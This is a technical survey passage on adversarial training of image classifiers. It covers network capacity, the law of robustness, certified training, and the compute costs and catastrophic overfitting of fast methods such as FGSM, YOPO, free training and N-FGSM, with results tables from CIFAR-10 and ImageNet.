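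The collapse makes sense because training minimises the loss under attack. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image, whatever the attacker does. A small network that distinguishes the digits may do well on clean images but be confidently wrong on attacked ones. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 1% under attack, its loss is 4.6, twice that of the constant answer. A network that cannot fit the attacked images therefore gets a lower loss by ignoring the image.

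The CIFAR-10 experiments compared an ordinary residual network with a version ten times as wide, WideResNet-34-10. Counting the weights layer by layer gives about 0.46 million for the ordinary network and 46 million for the wide one. The last column is the average loss on the training images, which were attacked in the FGSM and PGD runs.

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training loss |
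|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Ordinary | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Networks trained with FGSM were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, but their accuracy under PGD was zero. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on clean images with ImageNet, and named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

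In the PGD rows, the simple network's training loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of 33% for the correct class, and the wide network's loss of 0.0218 to 98%. The simple network could not fit the attacked training images, while the wide one fitted them almost perfectly. On test images, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under PGD by only 2.1. These CIFAR-10 results support a weaker claim than Mądry and colleagues' conclusion that capacity is crucial for robustness. Having a hundred times as many weights allowed the network to fit the attacked training images, but most of its robustness on those images did not carry over to new ones.

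### Why a robust decision boundary needs more capacity

Mądry and colleagues illustrate why robust classifiers need more capacity with a drawing of two classes of points that a straight line can separate. Under the ℓ∞ bound, the permitted changes to a point fill a square around it, and a robust classifier must give the whole square the same label. Some squares cross the line, so an attacker can move their points to the wrong side. A boundary that separates the squares has to bend around them, and a network needs more capacity to represent this boundary than a straight line.

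For CIFAR-10, the square becomes a cube in 3,072 dimensions. Changing one value by 8 levels moves the image a straight-line distance of 8, while changing every value by 8 moves it 8 × √3072, or about 443. The cube's corners are therefore much further from the original image than its faces are, and a robust network has to classify the images at the corners correctly too.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a related argument about linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the weights have an average size of m, an attacker who can change each of 3,072 pixel values by ε can change the sum by ε × m × 3,072. Shrinking the weights reduces this change but also reduces the differences between the classes. A network with hidden layers can avoid this problem by keeping its output nearly constant around each training image and changing it steeply in between.

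The drawing is only an illustration. How much capacity a given dataset needs depends on how close its classes are compared with ε. If the squares are small and the classes are far apart, the straight line still separates them.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a theorem that formalizes the idea of a function that is flat around its training points. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in input that caused it, using ordinary straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). A small constant guarantees that small changes to the input have small effects.

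For n training examples with d input values each, and a network with p parameters, the law states that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The symbol ≳ omits logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise in the labels. Fitting n examples generally takes about n parameters. With p = n, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is √d, which is 28 for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. Reducing the bound to a constant takes p = nd, or d times as many parameters as fitting alone.

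The theorem has three assumptions:

- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs. It holds for high-dimensional Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere.
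- The labels contain some noise, and the function fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow.

The main idea of the proof is to bound the probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits random labels of +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, the function's outputs cluster around their mean, so at least one of the two labels is far from the mean. The probability that a random input produces that label is at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the n examples have that label, so the probability of fitting them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

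A class of networks with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits the data is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²). That probability is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p, which is the bound given by the law.

The bound is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training image with its label and adds a smooth bump around each, which takes n(d + 1) parameters, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. WideResNet-70-16 has 266 million parameters, more than the number of pixel values in the training set.

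"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law, under which robustly fitting n training examples of dimension d takes at least on the order of nd parameters, with the MNIST experiment of Mądry and colleagues. It calls the comparison highly speculative. Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so d should be an effective dimension well below the 784 pixels of an image. If d is between 15 and 150, nd is between about 10⁶ and 10⁷. In the experiment, networks became robust between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ parameters. The ranges overlap, and the prediction is at least closer to the experimental result than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which the paper puts on the order of 10⁴ parameters.

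Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust ImageNet models need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. This estimate assumes 14 million images, the size of the full collection, and an effective dimension of about 2,000. Robust networks usually train on the subset of 1.28 million images, which lowers the estimate to about 2.6 billion parameters. They also mention a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, though they doubt that it suits their setting. With that value, 51 million parameters would be enough for the subset. The choice of effective dimension alone changes the prediction by a factor of about 50, so the prediction is not much use for choosing a network.

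Later work shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry condition on the data and covers every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞, for which Bubeck and Sellke had expected a similar result but not proved one. For any bounded data, its bound grows as n to the power 1/d. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, this is 1.004, which makes the bound practically uninformative. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) describes a second bound from the 2022 paper, √(n/p), for networks whose weights are not too large. This bound has no factor of d, so the need for d times as many parameters comes from isoperimetry.

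Peter also proves a version of the law with explicit constants, which he has not tried to optimise. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most √(nd/p) divided by 512, which for MNIST with p = n is no more than 0.055. Any function that gives opposite labels, +1 and −1, to two images of length 1 already needs a constant of at least 1. The theorem therefore supports the form of the trade-off between size and smoothness, but not particular parameter counts.

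The law is also only a lower bound, so a large network can still be fragile. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues, who found that random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, stay non-robust at every size considered. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that, because of the third assumption, the law does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise.

All this theory was developed after the networks it is meant to explain. By 2021, most researchers were already using WideResNets because of experimental results.

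### ImageNet from 2017 to 2019

On ImageNet, researchers first stayed with Inception networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) used Inception v3 and the larger Inception ResNet v2. The method added adversarial examples made against other, already trained networks to the training data, mainly to defend against attackers who cannot see inside the network.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports the first PGD training on ImageNet. The method adds a loss term that encourages similar class scores for a clean image and its attacked version. Training ran on 53 workers with one Nvidia P100 GPU each, of which 50 supplied gradients and three were backups. The paper explains that it used this much hardware because every attack step needs a full round of backpropagation, so the computation grows with the number of steps. Its stated reason for choosing Inception v3 was to make the results easier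 to compare with those of Kurakin and colleagues, not to reduce computation.

The robustness turned out to be weak. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) repeated the method with a 101-layer ResNet and measured 38.1% accuracy under a 10-step attack but 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. On a 152-layer ResNet, training with 30 attack steps instead of 10 raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%.

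Xie and Yuille used 128 GPUs for their own runs. Their usual batch of 4,096 images put 32 on each GPU, the same number as on each worker in the 2018 project and each machine in 2016. The GPU counts therefore show how many images were processed at once, but are a poor measure of total computation. Training with 30 attack steps takes 21 times the computation of ordinary training, by the careful count given earlier.

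In their main architectural experiment, they added residual blocks. They trained only on attacked images and used the test settings from earlier work on feature denoising, which changes the network to filter noise from its internal values.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
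| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

(The text gives 68.7% clean accuracy for the deepest network, which does not match the paper's table.) The perturbation bound is 16 levels, four times the usual one for ImageNet. But the attack is targeted, so it must push each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. These accuracies are therefore not comparable with those on RobustBench.

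Robust accuracy rose by about 2.2 points for each doubling of depth and had not levelled off at 638 layers. Going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 added 2.4 points, while the same change in ordinary training added only 0.5 points to clean accuracy. This is good evidence that adversarial training benefits more from depth than ordinary training does, though the differences between successive depths are small, and chance may have affected some of them.

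Changes to the training procedure mattered at least as much. Removing clean images from the training batches raised ResNet-152 from 20.9% to 39.2%. A change to batch normalisation added another three points. This operation rescales each channel, normally using the current batch's mean and variance during training and stored averages during testing. Xie and Yuille switched to the stored averages for the last ten epochs of training, which took no extra computation and gave a larger gain than doubling the depth.

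The same experiments allow a rough comparison between using extra computation for depth and using it for more attack steps. On ResNet-152, going from 5 attack steps to 30 raises the count from 13 forward passes to 63, or 4.8 times the computation. Robust accuracy rose from 37.8% to 42.2%, but clean accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-638 takes about 4.2 times the computation, if arithmetic grows in proportion to depth. This added 4.5 points of robust accuracy and 5.1 points of clean accuracy. Adding depth was therefore the better use of computation, at least once the attack already had several steps.

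The following table puts the networks in order.

| Year | Source | Dataset | Network | Attack in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | MNIST | maxout, 1,600 units per layer | FGSM |
| 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | Inception v3 | one step |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | two convolutional layers, 32 and 64 filters | PGD-40 |
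| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-7 |
| 2017 | *Ensemble Adversarial Training* | ImageNet | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | examples from other networks |
| 2018 | *Adversarial Logit Pairing* | ImageNet | Inception v3 | PGD-10 |
| 2019 | Xie and Yuille | ImageNet | ResNet-152 to ResNet-638 | PGD-30 |

### A small network for trials and a wide one for results

Few groups had 128 GPUs, and most research on training methods used CIFAR-10. On this dataset, researchers came to use a ResNet-18 for preliminary experiments and a WideResNet with a widening factor of 10 or more for the main results.

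A forward pass takes about 1.1 GFLOPs in the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, about 13 in WideResNet-34-10 and 77.6 in WideResNet-70-16. Debenedetti and colleagues report a 16-day training run on four GPUs for WideResNet-70-16. The same run with ResNet-18 would take between five and six hours if the GPUs worked at the same speed. A researcher can therefore test a dozen settings on ResNet-18 in a few days and then train the large network once.

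In their 2019 work on TRADES, Zhang and colleagues studied the weight β on a small residual network and used WideResNet-34-10 to compare their method with earlier defences. In the experiment logs of the *robust overfitting* code repository, trials of different learning rates similarly use a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, which is a ResNet-18 with the operations inside each block reordered. A separate set of runs covers WideResNets with widening factors from 1 to 20. Wang and colleagues still divided their experiments by network size in 2023, repeating runs on WideResNet-28-10 and reserving WideResNet-70-16 for their best result.

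Researchers often complained about how much computation the attack required. Kurakin and colleagues did so in 2016, and Shafahi and colleagues gave it as the reason so few teams had trained robust ImageNet models. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) wrote more cautiously, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, that robust training may be "more resource-consuming". These remarks explain why people wanted attacks that needed less computation and ran their trials on small networks, but not why the large network was a WideResNet.

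Mądry and colleagues enlarged their network by widening it, while Xie and Yuille, working on ImageNet, made theirs deeper. Neither group compared the two approaches, so the early experiments show that larger networks do better but not whether widening is the best way to enlarge them. Width may have suited the hardware, because a GPU can compute the channels of one layer in parallel but has to compute the layers one after another. This explanation is an inference, as is most of what follows.

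Comparability is the most likely reason researchers kept using WideResNets. A new loss function is convincing only if it beats the old one on the same network, and by 2019 the published accuracies to beat were for WideResNet-34-10. The 2018 ImageNet project gave comparability as its reason for choosing Inception v3. The computation required probably also discouraged researchers from switching to a new design, because they would have had to do a full adversarial training run for each earlier method, whereas they could reuse published WideResNet results without retraining.

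### Certified training stayed with small networks

Certified training aims for a proof that no permitted change to the input can alter the prediction. It has mostly used much smaller networks, though not because of the computation that attacks require.

A common method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the interval of values that the attacker can choose. It then computes intervals for the values in each layer in turn, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is proven robust. Each layer needs one calculation for the centres of the intervals and another for their widths, so the method takes about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary forward pass, much less than a ten-step attack.

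The method's weakness is that its intervals become too wide. For example, if two inputs, a and b, can each vary by ±1, and a layer computes a + b and a − b, both results can vary by ±2. If the next layer adds these results, the true answer is 2a, which varies by ±2, but interval arithmetic treats the results as independent and gives ±4.

Each repetition of this pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after ten layers the interval is 32 times too wide. In wider layers, with n values instead of two and weights of +1 and −1 arranged in the same way, each pair can widen the interval by a factor of n. (Both examples leave out the activation functions.) Training can keep the intervals narrow by restricting the weights, but this uses up much of the capacity that a larger network would add. Exact methods avoid the overestimate, but the computation they require grows far too quickly with network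 size.

Up to 2025, work on certified training under the ℓ∞ bound still usually used convolutional networks with about seven layers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the best methods could prove robustness for only a little over a third of the test images, while the leading adversarially trained networks kept more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack. The first figure is a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, but the gap explains why researchers who wanted high robust accuracy stayed with adversarial training and its large networks.

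## Cheaper ways to train on adversarial examples

Training against a K-step attack takes the equivalent of 2K + 3 forward passes per image, while ordinary training takes 3. Since 2019, researchers have tried to close this gap by sharing passes between the attack and the weight update, running most of the attack through a single layer, taking only one attack step, or skipping the attack for part of the run. On small networks, several of these methods come within a few points of multi-step training. But the best-known reductions in training time come more from smaller networks and shorter runs than from changes to the attack.

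### Free adversarial training

In an ordinary training step, the backward pass ends at the weights of the first layer. Continuing it to the image adds almost no computation and gives the gradient that an attack needs. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues uses one backward pass for both purposes:

1. The program runs a forward pass on a batch of images with their current perturbation.
2. One backward pass computes the gradients for the weights and for the images.
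3. The program updates the weights, moves the perturbation by the full ε along the sign of its gradient, and clips it to the permitted range.
4. It repeats these steps m times on the same batch. The next batch starts with the perturbation left over from this one.

Each repetition takes as much computation as an ordinary training step. To keep the total constant, the method divides the number of epochs by the number of repetitions, m. With m = 8, a run that uses as much computation as 200 ordinary epochs goes through the dataset only 25 times. The perturbation is also out of date, because the method computes its gradient from the weights before their latest update.

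These are the results for a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched the robustness of PGD-7 training in about the time ordinary training takes. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under the same attack was 25.88%, compared with 22.76% for PGD-7.

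The method was weaker on ImageNet. With a bound of 4/255, a free-trained ResNet-50 kept 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack. Training with two PGD steps gave 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. More repetition didn't help at a bound of 2/255, where raising m from 4 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 64.4% to 58.1% and robust accuracy from 43.4% to 40.0%.

### YOPO

YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", starts from the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. If f₀ is the first layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, the chain rule gives the gradient for the image:

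$$\nabla_x L = p \cdot \nabla_x f_0(x)$$

Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass, but the other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO-m-n makes m full passes for each batch. After each one, it holds p fixed and updates the perturbation n times using only the first layer. It also sums the weight gradients from all m passes into a single weight update, so it uses every full pass for both training and the attack.

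The first layer of a WideResNet is a convolution that turns 3 colours into 16 channels. It has 432 weights and needs about 0.44 million multiplications per image, compared with 236 million for a typical later layer at k = 10. The n extra updates therefore take almost no computation, but they may also achieve little. If f₀ is just this convolution, it is linear, so its derivative is the same at every point. With p fixed, all n updates then push each pixel value in the same direction, and three updates of 2 levels amount to one update of 6. YOPO-5-3 would be close to a five-step attack with large steps. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced YOPO, describe free training as essentially YOPO-m-1 with the weights updated at different times.

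They measured the following on a 34-layer WideResNet:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times faster than PGD-10. Zhang and colleagues say that an epoch of YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation as an epoch of PGD-5, yet the PGD-5 run took 3.3 times as long as the YOPO-5-3 run. The YOPO-5-3 run must therefore have had far fewer epochs, which saved more time than the reduction in computation per epoch did. Using fewer full passes also weakens the result, and YOPO-3-5 scored almost five points lower than YOPO-5-3.

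YOPO's lead over free training disappears when both use the same network and batch size. Under those conditions, Shafahi and colleagues reached 48.03% with free training at m = 10, against YOPO's 47.98%.

The multi-step baselines in such comparisons can also be too weak. On a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured 32.51% robust accuracy for PGD-3 and 44.72% for YOPO-5-3. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 48.43% with two PGD steps on the same kind of network, under a stronger test attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion credit a better step size (ε/2) and learning-rate schedule. By the count used here, two-step training takes 7 forward passes per image and YOPO-5-3 takes 15, so the well-tuned short attack reached higher accuracy with less computation.

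### Fast adversarial training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, returned to FGSM, which earlier work had dismissed because networks trained on it had no resistance to PGD. Their one change was to start the attack from a random point within the permitted range. The attack then takes a single step of 1.25ε, or 10 levels for ε = 8, and clips the result. This takes 5 forward passes per image.

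They combined it with two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. One is a cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero to a maximum and falls back to zero, and allows much shorter runs. The other is arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, while the original PGD training took about 80 hours.

| Training | Network | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
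|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original recipe | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| PGD-7, fast recipe | PreActResNet-18 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8, original recipe | WideResNet-32-10 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 8, fast recipe | PreActResNet-18 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| FGSM with random start, fast recipe | PreActResNet-18 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |

(The test attack had 50 steps and 10 restarts for the fast recipes and only 20 steps for the original ones.)

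PGD-7 training time fell from 4,966 minutes to 68.8, a factor of 72, with the attack unchanged. Replacing the seven steps with one cut this to 12.2 minutes, a further factor of 5.6. Wong and colleagues measured the 4,966 minutes by running the original PGD code on their own machine, so hardware doesn't explain the first drop. Only the 785 minutes for free training come from different hardware, and their own rerun took 674 minutes.

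The total can be split further using their times per epoch. The original PGD-7 recipe took 1,456 seconds per epoch for 205 epochs, and the fast recipe took 105 seconds per epoch. Dividing the total times by the times per epoch gives about 39 epochs for the fast PGD-7 run and 29 for the FGSM run. The network's share is estimated from the FLOPs of a forward pass, about 13 billion for WideResNet-34-10 and 1.1 billion for ResNet-18.

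| Change | Time falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Smaller network | about 12 |
| 16-bit arithmetic and other differences | about 1.2 |
| 205 epochs to about 39 | 5.2 |
| Seven attack steps to one | 4.1 |
| About 39 epochs to about 29 | 1.4 |
| Total | 408 |

The smaller network saved the most time. The shorter schedule came second, reducing training time by a factor of 7 over both stages, and the single-step attack reduced it by a factor of 4.1. 16-bit arithmetic accounted for only a small share of the savings, which is supported by an ImageNet experiment in which that change alone cut FGSM training from 14.6 hours to 12.1.

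Training with FGSM also gave 4.6 points lower robust accuracy than training with PGD-7 on the same network. To reach 45% robust accuracy, the fast recipe took 6.3 minutes with FGSM, 17.5 with PGD-7 and 17.4 with free training. Free training gained less from the cyclic schedule and needed 80 epochs, compared with 10 for PGD-7.

Surprisingly, the small network beat the wide one under PGD-7 and under a stronger test attack. The most likely reason is the short schedule. Long adversarial training often lowers robust accuracy on new images even while the network keeps improving on its training images, an effect known as robust overfitting. A comparison of robust networks that ignores the schedule can therefore get the effect of size backwards.

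On ImageNet, the single-step method took 12.1 hours and free training took 52.2 hours on the same four GPUs. Robust accuracy was about equal with a bound of 2/255, but with 4/255 the single-step method's accuracy was 0.9 points lower under attack and 5 points lower on clean images. Much of the time saved again came from the schedule, which used 15 epochs instead of 92 and smaller images at the start of training.

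Wong and colleagues also checked that the test attack had not overstated this robustness by missing adversarial examples. They trained two small MNIST networks, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and used an exact solver to count the test images whose classification no permitted change could alter. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1 of its range, the solver proved this for 96.8% of images on the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% on the PGD-trained one.

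### Catastrophic overfitting

The random start doesn't always work. When Wong and colleagues raised the step size from 10 to 16 levels, accuracy under PGD fell from 46.06% to 0.00%, while clean accuracy rose to 86.05%. Starting from the unaltered image with a step of 8 also gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting. It can happen within a single epoch, so stopping training just before it happens preserves some robustness. For the 16-level step, early stopping gave 40.38% robust accuracy, but only 70.93% on clean images.

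Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD, which the network had not trained on, dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%.

The collapse stems from FGSM's assumption that the gradient is the same everywhere within the permitted range. If that holds, the single step finds the exact worst permitted change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A value of 1 means the two gradients have the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The loss surface had become so curved that the gradient at the starting point no longer indicated where the loss was high. Before the collapse,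 the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step had been almost as strong as the longer attack.

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because training has to cover the whole permitted range of perturbations, while plain FGSM produces only the corners of that range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD-10 perturbation to a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD-10, so training doesn't need to cover the whole range.

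Their own explanation is that the random start makes perturbations shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. For a step of size α, the typical change to one pixel value is at most

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With ε = 8, this gives 7.1 levels for a step of 10 and exactly 8 for a step of 16. A 16-level step moves every value to the edge of its range, wherever it started, so the perturbation is as long as that of plain FGSM, which fits the collapse at 16. Shortening the plain FGSM step to 7 levels, with no randomness, gave 45.35% with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.60% from a random start.

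The random start only raises the perturbation bound at which the problem appears. In the same experiments, plain FGSM worked up to a bound of 6/255 and FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255, but its robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger bounds.

### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds to the training loss a penalty equal to one minus the gradient alignment, which pushes the network to keep its loss surface nearly linear around each image. It prevented the collapse at every bound they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs.

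GradAlign's penalty contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate that gradient again. This made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. If FGSM takes 5 forward passes, GradAlign takes about 15, as many as PGD with six steps. The extra computation isn't justified at the usual bound of 8/255, where GradAlign reached 47.58% robust accuracy and two-step PGD reached 48.43% with less than half the computation. GradAlign is more useful at large bounds, where training with short attacks collapses. At 16/255, adding it to two-step PGD prevented the collapse.

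de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a remedy that takes no more computation than FGSM. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε to the image, takes a full FGSM step from there, and doesn't clip the result to the permitted range. The total change to a pixel value can therefore reach 3ε, or 24 levels.

Clipping can remove most of the FGSM step. Suppose that a pixel value of 120 receives noise of +14 and becomes 134. The FGSM step then takes it to 142 or 126, depending on the sign of the gradient. Without clipping, these two outcomes are 16 levels apart. Clipping to the permitted range of 112 to 128 would turn 142 into 128, leaving them only 2 levels apart, so the perturbation would be mostly noise.

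In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign across a range of perturbation bounds using a third of the training compute.

This result counts against the explanation by length. By the same measure as above, a typical N-FGSM change is about 12 levels if the noise and the step are independent, well above the 8 of plain FGSM, but training doesn't collapse. According to de Jorge and colleagues, strong noise seems to smooth the loss surface much as GradAlign's explicit penalty does, and their plots of the surface after training look alike for the two methods. Loss of local linearity remains the best explanation of why training collapses, but it's still partly unclear why noise prevents that loss.

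### Does the collapse depend on the architecture?

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a small, shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four 3 by 3 filters, trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 10/255. The network collapsed around epoch 6, with the same simultaneous drop in PGD accuracy and gradient alignment. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and its weights kept growing. When they set that filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filters in deep networks.

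They also proved that a one-layer network with random initial weights and very many filters has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5. Such a network starts out nearly linear around each image and can become strongly curved only through training. This explains why FGSM training always seems to work at first.

Extra width does not protect the network either. Mądry and colleagues trained a simple and a wide network with FGSM, and both had zero accuracy under PGD.

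Results on ImageNet differed from those on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 trained with plain FGSM didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM didn't, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs with other random seeds, and the dataset, bound and training schedule all changed along with the network.

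The exact onset can differ between studies even on the same network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start was safe at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, but de Jorge and colleagues saw it fail at that setting with the same architecture and 30 epochs of training. Small differences in the training code probably decide the outcome near the threshold. Convincing evidence that width or depth affects the onset would require many seeds at each size.

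### Delaying the attack

Another way to save computation is to use adversarial examples only in the later part of training. Gupta and colleagues replaced the first phase of PGD training with ordinary training and reported that this cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 without loss of accuracy. With a ten-step attack, reaching a factor of 2.5 requires ordinary training for about 70% of the epochs.

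The collapse experiments give some support to this idea. Early in training, a single attack step is nearly as strong as ten, so the extra steps are largely wasted. For the same reason, other researchers have started with FGSM and switched to PGD later. Andriushchenko and Flammarion object that in the worst case this takes as much computation as using PGD throughout.

Delaying the attack also adds settings to choose, such as when to start it and the separate learning rates and batch sizes that Mendes and colleagues tuned for the two phases. Finding good values can use up part of the computation saved in one run.

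Single-step training can help with that search. Mendes and colleagues found that its results correlate strongly with those of PGD training for the same settings. A tuning program can therefore try most settings with the single-step attack and use PGD only for the promising ones, which made their search up to 2.1 times more efficient. Single-step training only has to rank the settings correctly for this to work, but a collapse would spoil the ranking, because a setting can fail with FGSM and work well with PGD.

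### How the methods compare in 2026

By 2026 there were dozens of single-step methods, most of them tested with different schedules and tricks. Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them in one codebase for *FastAT Benchmark*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. Every run lasted 100 epochs and used no extra data, and each result is the average of three random seeds.

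This selection is for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 30 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 |

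FGSM-RS-CS changes the training procedure so that the loss develops more smoothly, LIET removes label information from the starting perturbation, and NuAT penalises differences in the network's output around each image. The paper does not give the perturbation bound or the GPU model, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods with each other than with results from elsewhere.

The best single-step methods come within half a percentage point of PGD's robust accuracy in around 40% of the training time. N-FGSM is about as robust as GradAlign and trains in a third of the time. Free training matched PGD-7 in 2019 but is now six points behind PGD.

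PGD without weight averaging scored 44.33%, and most of the methods in the table would appear to beat it. Pan and Yao write that every method received weight averaging, but the separate rows suggest that plain PGD did not. Averaging the weights took about 1% more time and added six points, a larger gain than the difference between N-FGSM and PGD in the table.

Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. This works as early stopping and hides many collapses, though not all, which explains why plain FGSM scores 37% instead of zero. A method called ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one of its three runs must have failed almost completely. The standard deviation under PGD-10 was only 3.5 points, and selecting by PGD-10 accuracy didn't screen out the failure.

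Some methods also do much worse on harder datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 10.20%, while PGD with weight averaging reached 19.77%. LIET reached 19.88% in 40% of the time PGD took.

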